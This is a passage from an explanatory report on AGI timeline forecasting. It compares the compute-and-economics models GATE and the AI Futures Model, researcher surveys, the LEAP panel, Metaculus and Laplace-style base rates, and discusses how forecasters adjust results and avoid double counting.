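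The model treats the economy as a set of tasks, 10% of which are already automated at the start. On the default settings, no more tasks are automated until effective training compute reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 3 × 10³⁶ operations. Running an AI system for longer can substitute for at most about a 300-fold increase in training compute.

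The tasks complement one another, so those that only people can do limit output. With GATE's default parameters, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would double world output if capital stayed fixed and displaced workers could not change jobs. If AI could do 90% of tasks, output would rise tenfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so a planner who foresees full automation has good reason to spend heavily long before AI earns much revenue.

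The planner cannot buy all the chips at once, because factories take about two years to build and the price rises with the speed of expansion. Under GATE's formula, each unit of compute costs about 1.3 times the normal price when the planner adds 10% to the stock in a year, 3.75 times when it adds 50%, and ten times when it adds 100%. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

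Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reports that the default settings immediately assign 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, although the model starts from actual compute spending of about $200 billion. World economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with median parameters.

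*GATE* gives examples of policies that a user could enter, including a cap on the size of training runs, a tax on hardware, and a subsidy or tax on AI research. The planner adjusts its spending in response. A hardware tax makes chips a worse investment, so the planner buys fewer and may put the money into software research or consumption instead. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, so a cap due in 2030 would change spending from the first year. Real companies usually get much less notice of a new law.

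GATE measures research input in money and sets λ at 0.14, so halving spending on software research initially slows the improvement of algorithms by only about 9%. Ending chip purchases would have a larger effect, because the stock of compute would start shrinking by 30% a year. Even then, effective compute would keep growing at first, because algorithmic efficiency initially grows by 70% a year and applies to all existing chips.

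Investor confidence enters through an optional part of the model in which the planner does not know how far automation can go. By default, the planner considers five possibilities. AI may eventually do every task, or it may stop at one of four lower shares of tasks. If the planner gives each possibility the same probability, full automation starts with a 20% chance. When AI passes the lowest of the four limits, the planner rules that limit out and raises the chance of full automation to 25%, then to 33%, 50% and 100% as AI passes the others. This uncertainty can reduce or delay investment.

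However, the model cannot produce a crash caused by disappointment. The paper assumes that full automation is possible, so each discovery the planner makes about the limits of automation is good news. To represent investors who lose faith in AI, a user would have to change the planner's beliefs from outside the model.

Another option accounts for competitors copying a company's research, which leaves the company with only part of the benefit. It makes the planner act as if research were worth a fraction of its true value, one eighth by default. The planner commits to a full plan on that basis and does not revise it when research turns out to be more productive than assumed.

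### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, covers the leading AI company instead of the whole economy. The group estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from trends in time horizon, coding uplift or revenue. It does not derive this requirement from the brain, as Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI do, because it thinks capability measures now provide better evidence.

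The model's external inputs are two projected time series, for the company's compute and for its human staff. From these it calculates progress in a loop:

1. Human and AI coders together supply a quantity of coding labour. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much the AI coders add.
2. Coding labour and the chips available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one.
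4. The findings make algorithms more efficient, though ideas become harder to find.
5. More efficient algorithms and more training computation raise effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and research.

Before the Automated Coder (AC), AI contributes mainly by writing code. Once AI does all the coding, the supply of chips for experiments limits further gains. The time from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) therefore depends heavily on how good the AI's research taste already is and how fast it improves. After the SAR, AI does all the research, and the central question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

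*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* examines a simplified case in which only research taste improves and the supply of chips is constant. With median parameters, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over three months at the old ratio and 26 months at the new one. The group is very uncertain about this. Doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model. In the full model, growth in compute also speeds up progress, so a company can still reach superintelligence when better research taste alone would not be enough.

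Changes to the causal structure moved the forecast considerably later. With Eli Lifland's median parameters and a superexponential time-horizon curve, the *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 as the arrival date of a superhuman coder, while the new model gave December 2031. About two of the five years come from a smaller effect of early AI assistance. In the old model, doubling researchers' productivity implicitly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress permanently, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting the chips needed for experiments added about another, and updated parameters account for the rest.

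In August 2026 the group added an explicit simulation of training. In the simulation, a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a model with it, which made very fast feedback less likely. The change also lets the group estimate the effects of policies that restrict compute. The projections of compute and staff still dated from December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had come to expect more investment than those projections implied.

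A shock to compute affects this model in three places, because chips train models, run experiments and run the AI coders. Restrictions on hiring or immigration would change the staff series. A ban on AI-written code would require changing the model's feedback loop, since the company would have the capability but could not use it to speed up research.

### Where the spending path comes from

| Model | How it sets future compute or spending | What happens if investors lose confidence |
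|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Fixed path for spending, up to a ceiling | Nothing, until the forecaster writes a new path |
| Davidson (2023) | Share of world output that grows at set rates | Nothing, until the user lowers the share |
| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Projected series for the leading company's compute | Nothing, until the forecaster lowers the series |
| GATE (2025) | Planner weighs expected returns each year | The planner invests less, and output and later investment fall too |

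Epoch AI published a simpler interactive model that extrapolates investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress, then estimates the probability that enough compute for transformative AI will be available. If a forecaster draws the growth rate of investment in such a model from a probability distribution, some simulated futures will look like an investment crash. This widens the range of forecast dates, but spending is low in those simulations by chance, not because AI has disappointed investors or interest rates have risen.

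The difference matters most after the initial shock. If investors began to doubt that AI will ever do more than half of all tasks, a forecaster using the AI Futures Model could enter that doubt as 30% less compute from 2028. The model would then calculate how much later the AC arrives, given fewer experiments, smaller training runs and less help from AI. It would not cut compute further in 2029 to reflect the lower revenue from weaker AI. The group's revenue method calculates how much a company earns at each level of capability, but the model doesn't use those earnings to set compute. A forecaster who expects a second round of cuts must add it to the compute series.

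In GATE, the user would raise the probability of the limit at half of all tasks. The planner then expects a lower return and buys fewer chips. Training runs grow more slowly and AI automates fewer tasks, so output is lower and there is less to invest the following year. Slower expansion also makes each new chip cheaper, which partly offsets the fall in spending. The planner's choices and GATE's equations determine the size of these effects, so the user doesn't have to guess each one separately.

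GATE can represent a change in expected returns, but it leaves out much of what happens in a real crash, including panic that spreads as one company's losses weaken the finances of others. It has no share prices, loans or competing companies, so a developer cannot go bankrupt because lenders refuse to refinance its data centres. It also cannot show how competition might sustain investment in a crash, if companies kept spending for fear of falling behind.

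### Objections and replies

Nobody knows the main parameters well. *GATE* uses a range for the training requirement that spans a factor of 100 million. Because the supply of compute grows exponentially, at 2.7 doublings a year, the whole range corresponds to only about ten years. An error in the growth rate can matter just as much, since halving the rate would add more than 13 years to the time needed to reach the central estimate of the requirement. Spending drives much of that growth, so a forecaster who is unsure about future investment should worry about that at least as much as about how much computation the brain does.

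The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses, but argues that a model at least makes them explicit, so readers can replace them and see what changes. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and recommends the model mainly for studying the general dynamics of automation. It also warns that some parameter settings cause errors in the numerical solution.

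Another objection is that effective compute reduces every kind of progress to one number. It treats a discovery that only lowers the compute needed for an existing ability the same as one that makes a new ability possible. The scale may also miss physical limits. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond roughly 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. That is far below its central requirement of 3 × 10³⁶, although better algorithms could make up part of the difference. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also wrote that it was becoming harder to treat training compute as one quantity that determines capability.

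The GATE paper replies that researchers do not understand the different kinds of progress well enough to model them separately, and that few other quantities predict AI progress as well as compute does. It cites Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1976 that the part of the human brain that handles vision was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computer vision systems of the day. Chips improving at their historical pace would close that gap in about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around 2016. This is a good result for such an old forecast, but one success that the paper selected afterwards is weak evidence for the method.

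These models do not include data as a separate input. According to GATE's paper, this could make the model's dates too early, especially for work that AI can learn only through physical experiments. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland corrects for this by hand. The models therefore have no obvious input for a shock such as a court ruling against training on copyrighted text. A forecaster would have to represent it as slower algorithmic progress or a higher compute requirement.

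GATE's investment figures have drawn the most surprise. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out the default scenario's 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. In one set of simulations, Epoch AI found that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Epoch AI saw this partly as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. It also cautioned that modellers who keep adding obstacles until the results look normal may be building in the answer they want.

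But a planner who values every future benefit to humanity has much more reason to invest than a company that must repay its lenders and will share the gains with competitors. Assuming that full automation is possible raises spending further. Epoch AI reports that even with uncertainty about how much work AI can automate, more than a fifth of world output can still be reinvested in AI. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how a change in expected returns would spread than for estimating how many years it would add. Epoch AI says the model still needs to be calibrated to real-world data. This is difficult at present because GATE does not produce interest rates or wages. If it did, forecasters could compare them with actual ones long before AGI arrives.

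## Baselines from surveys, forecasting panels and base rates

Forecasters can also ask people for dates, or estimate them from how long an effort has gone on without success. Respondents can consider things that no model has a parameter for, such as how a legislature would react to a disaster. But they report only a date, so the wording of the question is almost the only evidence of which shocks they allowed for.

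### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted, replied to the first round in 2016. For the third round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports collecting authors' names from six publication venues, emailing researchers at 18,459 working addresses and offering them $50 to take part. About 15% answered at least one question.

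Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks. Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Except for the latest round, the dates below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
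|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts did not publish the latest round of its survey until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 invitations produced a response, and that 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered the month OpenAI released o1, so the survey predates most of the progress from which trend forecasters now extrapolate.

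The sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These staff see unreleased models, and including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier.

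### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each researcher it surveys to one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability distribution in either format.

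Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 answers. These are the median responses for all tasks:

| Fixed probabilities | Median answer | Fixed years | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

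The first group gave the milestone a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, while the second gave it only 30%. When Grace and colleagues fitted full curves to the answers, the median was 17 years for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 for those given fixed years. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, and the gap between them is longer than many of the delays a forecaster might want to study.

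AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three points exactly, but Adamczewski found that more flexible curves hardly changed the combined result.

Averaging matters more because it can produce a forecast that no respondent holds. If half the respondents are sure the milestone will arrive by 2040 and the other half are sure it will take until after 2100, the average probability stays at 50% for sixty years. Answers to the occupations question come close to this pattern. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. He suggests showing the range of individual views alongside any combined curve and giving two dates instead of one median.

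### The assumption of no disruption

In the questionnaire's tasks question, AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence and then told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The resulting date is therefore a conditional forecast. AI Impacts described it that way when it published the 2022 results, but news reports can easily omit the condition.

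The instruction is reasonable because, as Grace and colleagues note, AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's course. Machine-learning specialists have no special knowledge of the chance of a war between great powers, for example, and the instruction leaves that estimate to others.

But the instruction is vague about the shocks that matter most. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic would clearly count as a major negative disruption. A pause on large training runs would disrupt AI research but leave most other science untouched, and a respondent who supports a pause might not call it negative. After an investment crash, scientists would still be working, but with fewer chips. Each respondent had to decide whether to allow for a pause or a crash. The survey's forecast is therefore less clearly conditional than Lifland's, which explicitly assumes development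 as fast as is technically feasible.

The occupations question did not include the instruction. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the gap between the two dates, which was still 56 years in the latest round. Another possible reason is that respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate could well make people more cautious about all occupations.

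The missing instruction can't explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance for all tasks within 40 years, but only 10% for all occupations within 50 years. If the two milestones are the same and a disruption would rule them out for the whole period, respondents would have to give such a disruption an 80% chance to get from 50% down to 10%, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The calculation is rough because these medians come from different people, but very few AI researchers can think a disruption to science is that likely.

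Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes it harder for readers to pick whichever date suits them, but it also mixes answers that assume no disruption with answers that don't. The combined forecast is therefore neither conditional on no disruption nor unconditional.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

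The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a two-part question about AGI that the panel answered in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the results defines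 AGI differently, referring to "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists then forecast when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

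The 2050 figure leaves out every future in which AGI fails to arrive this century. To get an unconditional forecast, those futures have to go back in:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100)

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That percentage is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, which puts the median around 2057. Adding back the futures in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never always moves the median later. If the chance of arrival were 60% instead of 80%, the middle column would have to reach 83%, which would happen after 2065. These figures combine the median answers to two separate questions, so an exact result would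 require each expert's answers to both.

AI Impacts asks people to imagine a world without major disruption, while LEAP's panelists assume only that AGI arrives before 2100. LEAP's 2050 median therefore includes scenarios in which a shock delays AGI within the century, such as a ten-year pause that moves its arrival from 2045 to 2055. The median excludes only shocks that keep AGI from arriving before 2100, and those lower the 80% probability that it arrives by then.

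Some of the other 20% may reflect doubts unrelated to shocks, such as doubts that AGI is technically possible or that a majority of the panel would ever agree that a system met the definition.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier question about scenarios for 2030. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match, and the institute reported these shares as probabilities. If everyone expects a quarter of the panel to misjudge the situation in 2030, the predicted share for a scenario could be 25% even though nobody thinks it will happen. The institute later changed the wording. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel agrees.

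LEAP's answers also show how hard it is to recover the reasons behind a date. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which at four months each would take until early 2027. The median expert expected eight hours to be reached in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. The experts may expect regulation or a shortage of money to slow progress, or they may distrust the trend. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' written explanations for their forecasts. Readers can sometimes tell from such explanations that a panelist thought about regulation, but seldom how many years the panelist added for it. The institute could learn more about this by asking for forecasts under named policies, as some panels have done.

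### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question and change it later. Two of its questions often appear in discussions of AGI. A user named Anthony opened one in January 2020, about the first "weakly general" AI. According to Metaculus (2023), a single unified system has to meet several criteria, including passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. (In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.)

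The other question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has stricter criteria. Manifold's prediction-market copy of the same title reproduces some of them, including a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges try to expose the machine. Both questions require one system to pass every test, so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify even if together they could pass them all.

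Neither question assumes that science or investment continues undisturbed. Metaculus scores forecasts against what actually happens. If a war or a ban delays the first qualifying system until 2050, a forecaster who was confident in 2030 loses points, even if 2030 would have been right without the interruption. To score well, forecasters must therefore account for regulation, war and recession, weighted by how likely they are.

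A forecaster's probability curve doesn't show how much they allowed for technical difficulty and how much for politics. In August 2025 the community's median for the general system was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before December 2027 and a quarter after December 2041. One forecaster might assign 25% to dates after 2041 because they think an international ban is likely, and another might submit an identical curve because they think conversation is easier to automate than the rest of the test. By late October 2025 the median was 11 months later, at June 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The platform records these changes, but not whether forecasters revised their views of the technology or of the politics.

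Forecasters also have less incentive to account for shocks than it seems. The general question can stay open until the end of 2199, and a forecaster may care little about points that arrive decades from now. Points would matter even less after a catastrophic war, so a forecaster who wants to win may underweight that possibility.

### A pause or a sales ban under each wording

A question's wording affects how a shock changes the forecast, even when the question has no explicit condition. AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so whether a machine can legally be used is irrelevant. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product, while Metaculus requires a public announcement but not a sale.

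| Question | Ten-year pause on large training runs | Long ban on selling the best models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Excluded if the respondent considers it a major negative disruption | No direct effect |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Included, unless developers already know how to build the machines | No direct effect |
| LEAP | Included if AGI still arrives before 2100 | AGI cannot count until a qualifying system goes on sale |
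| Metaculus, general AI | Included | No direct effect if the developer announces the system |

In the occupations question, full automation requires only that machines "could be built" for any occupation. A pause that kept researchers from learning how to build them would delay this milestone, but a law against building them would not if researchers already knew how.

These differences can lead to double counting. A forecaster who starts from the Metaculus median and adds two years for a possible pause counts the pause twice, because the community should already have allowed for it. Adding those two years to AI Impacts' date for all tasks is more reasonable, but that date may already include part of the delay if some respondents thought the instruction didn't cover a pause. LEAP's 2050 leaves out only the shocks that would prevent AGI until 2100, and the 80% already accounts for those.

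### Base rates

A forecaster who distrusts both trends and opinions can start from the fact that researchers have tried to build AGI for decades without success. Davidson (2021) developed this into a forecasting method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, two years before he built his compute model. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The basic version of the method treats each calendar year as one attempt with the same unknown probability of success, p (Epoch AI, *Grokking Semi-informative priors*).

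The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to conclude from a run of attempts when nothing else is known. Before the first attempt, suppose that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each further failure shifts weight towards low values of p. The chance of success at the next attempt is the average of p under the new weights:

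P(success next year) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The upper one equals 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the lower one 1 / (n + 1), which leaves

P(success next year) = 1 / (n + 2).

AI research became a field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. If the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 each count as a failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. But the same rule gives a 1 in 2 chance for 1957, the first year of research, when there were no earlier failures to count. Anyone who knew how hard new technologies are to build should have put the chance lower.

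Davidson therefore generalised the starting assumption. Let the initial weight on each p be proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), which is called a beta distribution. After n failures,

P(success next year) = a / (a + b + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. The number a acts like successes seen before the count began, and Davidson calls these virtual successes. If a is 1 and the chance of success in the first year was f, then b = 1/f − 1 and the formula becomes 1 / (1/f + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next k years and subtracting the result from 1 gives

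P(success within k years) = k / (1/f + n + k − 1).

If f is 1 in 300, then after 64 failures the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%. Laplace's rule, which sets f at 1 in 2, gives 16 / 81, or about 20%.

The result therefore depends heavily on a judgement about the first year. "Semi-informative" means that the forecaster bases this judgement on general knowledge, such as how other research fields with very ambitious goals have fared, and ignores the details of current AI systems. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because AI research had no clear first attempt with a sensible probability of success. The example partly supports this complaint, since the choice of f changes the answer fivefold. But even Laplace's very generous starting point gives only 20% by 2036, so the method constrains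 the forecast if you accept its assumptions.

Davidson also tried other definitions of an attempt, such as a year of one researcher's work or a given increase in the computation used to develop AI. He let AGI depend on several separate achievements and allowed some chance that it is impossible. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and plausible choices of assumptions gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

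The definition of an attempt determines whether a future shock can change the forecast. If an attempt is a calendar year, 2030 counts as one attempt whether companies spend a trillion dollars on AI that year or governments forbid all large training runs. If an attempt is a year of one researcher's work, halving the workforce halves the number of attempts per year. If an attempt is an increase in computation, a year without such an increase adds no attempts. The forecaster still has to supply the size of the cut, as in most of the compute models.

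All versions reflect past shocks through the record of years without AGI. Since 1956 AI research has gone through recessions and "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest. Suppose that 16 of the 64 years were winters with no chance of success. With f = 1/300, the yearly chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, which would then be an average of zero in the winter years and about 1 in 273 in the others. Applying that average to the next 16 years implicitly assumes four more winter years. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be between 5% and 6% instead of 4% if there were no winter years, and zero if all 16 were winter years.

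A base rate can only average over shocks that have already happened. The years since 1956 include several collapses in AI funding but no worldwide ban on training large models, so a base rate drawn from those years cannot be used to estimate how likely such a ban is or how long it would last.

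## Adjustments and the assumption of no deliberate slowdown

Whichever baseline they start from, forecasters have to decide how much to adjust it. They also decide, sometimes without noticing, whether their dates allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Either decision can move a forecast's median date by years.

### From a model's output to a published forecast

The timeline supplement to *AI 2027* shows model results and final forecasts side by side. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two models to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time horizons. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, estimated when AI would match the best humans on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for each way in which real work is harder. Three forecasters from FutureSearch also took part. These were the medians in April 2025:

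| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | not used | 2032 | 2033 |

The forecasters all published later dates than their models produced. Lifland's model gave December 2028, but he published 2030. He later attributed the difference to "unknown unknowns", meaning flaws in the model that he could not name.

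The model had at least one such flaw, a bug in how it calculated the speed-up from AI assistance, which was supposed to rise gradually between the present and the milestone. If the speed-up was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, it should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the bug made it 3.06. The forecasters disclosed in December 2025 that the bug had shifted the model's median by about nine months. That is a large part of the one to two years Lifland had added.

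The allowance for undiscovered mistakes should shrink when a bug is fixed, because there is one less reason for caution. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes in the group's next model, but less than before, because the group had tested it more thoroughly. He also added some time because he guessed that data would hold progress back a little more than the model assumes, at least where companies cannot fully rely on synthetic data (data generated by AI systems).

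Together these corrections moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) by about a year and a half, to mid-2032, and his 90% date by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. The larger change in the tail makes sense because a small bug in the model would shift the date by only months, while the AC could be decades away if the whole approach is wrong.

Adjusting for omissions can also make a forecast earlier. Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the AC from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress.

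Brendan Halstead considered adjustments in both directions for his first published forecast, in August 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, his version of the model gave the AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He had two reasons to expect it sooner: he thought companies would invest more than the model assumed, and early tests suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But he also considered that unknown unknowns could delay it, and that AI's unreliability might become the main obstacle. He decided that the model was too confident and cut the two figures to 60% and 80%.

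Halstead moved ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 to after 2035. This doubled the chance that the AC arrives after 2035 and left the chance that it arrives between the two dates at about 20%. If no AC has arrived by January 2030, the model's figures imply a 67% chance of one in the next five years (20 / 30), while his imply 50% (20 / 40).

Halstead also adjusted individual simulations. To allow for automated chip research, he capped the time from the AC to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with a 25% chance. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case sequential steps limit very fast progress. The size of each of these corrections is explicit, whereas the cuts to 60% and 80% combine several reasons into one judgement.

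Daniel Kokotajlo has adjusted his forecasts less. In December 2025 his intuition was that the AC was at most five years away, which was sooner than the model predicted. He mostly followed the model's forecast but gave his intuition some weight, partly because he had relied almost entirely on intuition for an earlier forecast that was fairly successful.

It is hard to know whether these adjustments improve forecasts. Lifland was glad he had added time in 2025 because 2030 later looked more accurate than December 2028. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was comparing one forecast with another. In November 2026 the group decided that even a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, which would make December 2028 too late. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of the three versions of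 the August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. Unknown errors can therefore make a model too slow as well as too fast.

### Combining several methods

Forecasters who use several methods also have to decide how much each one counts. In August 2026 each member of the AI Futures Project gave a weight to coding uplift, time horizons and revenue. The combined probability that the AC arrives by date t is a weighted average:

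F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the probabilities from the three methods, and the weights add up to 1. If the methods give 70%, 50% and 60% for arrival by 2030, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.62, or 62%. The group put the most weight on uplift. It considered time horizons easier to measure, and revenue the least direct sign of coding ability.

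Averaging distributions in this way does not make the forecast more certain when the methods agree. If three methods give the same median of 2028 and the same spread, the average has that spread too. Kokotajlo thought the agreement between his three methods justified some extra confidence, so he narrowed his distribution slightly by hand.

Kokotajlo also considered a fourth method, based on the group's estimate that events had moved at about 75% of the pace described in *AI 2027*. At that pace the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He moved his date forward by only one month in response, so he gave this method very little weight.

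### Double counting

A forecaster double-counts when an adjustment corrects for something the baseline already includes. Halstead noticed this risk when he considered AI's unreliability. Engineers already lose time to unreliable AI, so the present coding uplift and its growth rate both reflect the problem. He concluded that unreliability justified a further adjustment only if reliability improved more slowly than AI's other skills and so limited progress more than before.

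Suppose that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, but would double every four months if engineers could trust AI's work completely. A forecaster measures the five-month doubling time, then lengthens it by a quarter, to 6.25 months, to allow for unreliability. This counts unreliability twice, because it had already slowed the measured trend. Over the 4.25 doublings in Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, the adjustment adds more than five months to the forecast.

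An adjustment can also repeat a correction already included in a model's target. For the time-horizon model, Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on real work, measured against the best human workers. He set the target at ten years for METR's tasks and its way of timing people. The higher target requires another 4.3 doublings (log2(20)), or about 19 months at his median doubling time. Adding a year to Lifland's result because horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks would repeat much of this correction. However, Naam also argues that the gap between forecasts and real work keeps growing, which would justify a further adjustment because the higher target only covers a gap of fixed size.

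Allowances for the unknown are especially easy to count twice. The benchmarks-and-gaps model already included a final gap for unforeseen difficulties. Lifland's median for it was 5.5 months, Jurkovic's was 3 and FutureSearch's was 14.7, all measured at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland then added more time outside the model. The two allowances can cover different things, because the gap is for missing abilities and the later addition is for mistakes in the method. A critic quoted in *comments on ai 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that people always discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. That argument supports a longer allowance only if the existing one is too short.

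A forecaster can detect double counting by asking whether the baseline would be different if the factor had never existed. If data shortages held back some of the AI models in METR's series, the fitted doubling time already includes their average effect, and the forecaster should adjust only for an expected change in that effect. In a forecasting model with explicit inputs, the forecaster can remove the factor and run the model again. For example, the *AI 2027* model halved the growth rates of compute and algorithms after 2028. Restoring the earlier rates would show how much of an expected funding squeeze the model already included.

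These checks work only if the forecaster states the size of each adjustment. Halstead listed his reasons but published only their combined effect, so nobody else can tell how much of his ten-point cut is for reliability.

Averaging several people's forecasts can also cause double counting. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly because Lifland thought progress was slower. The average of their forecasts therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

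### What the forecasts assume about slowdowns

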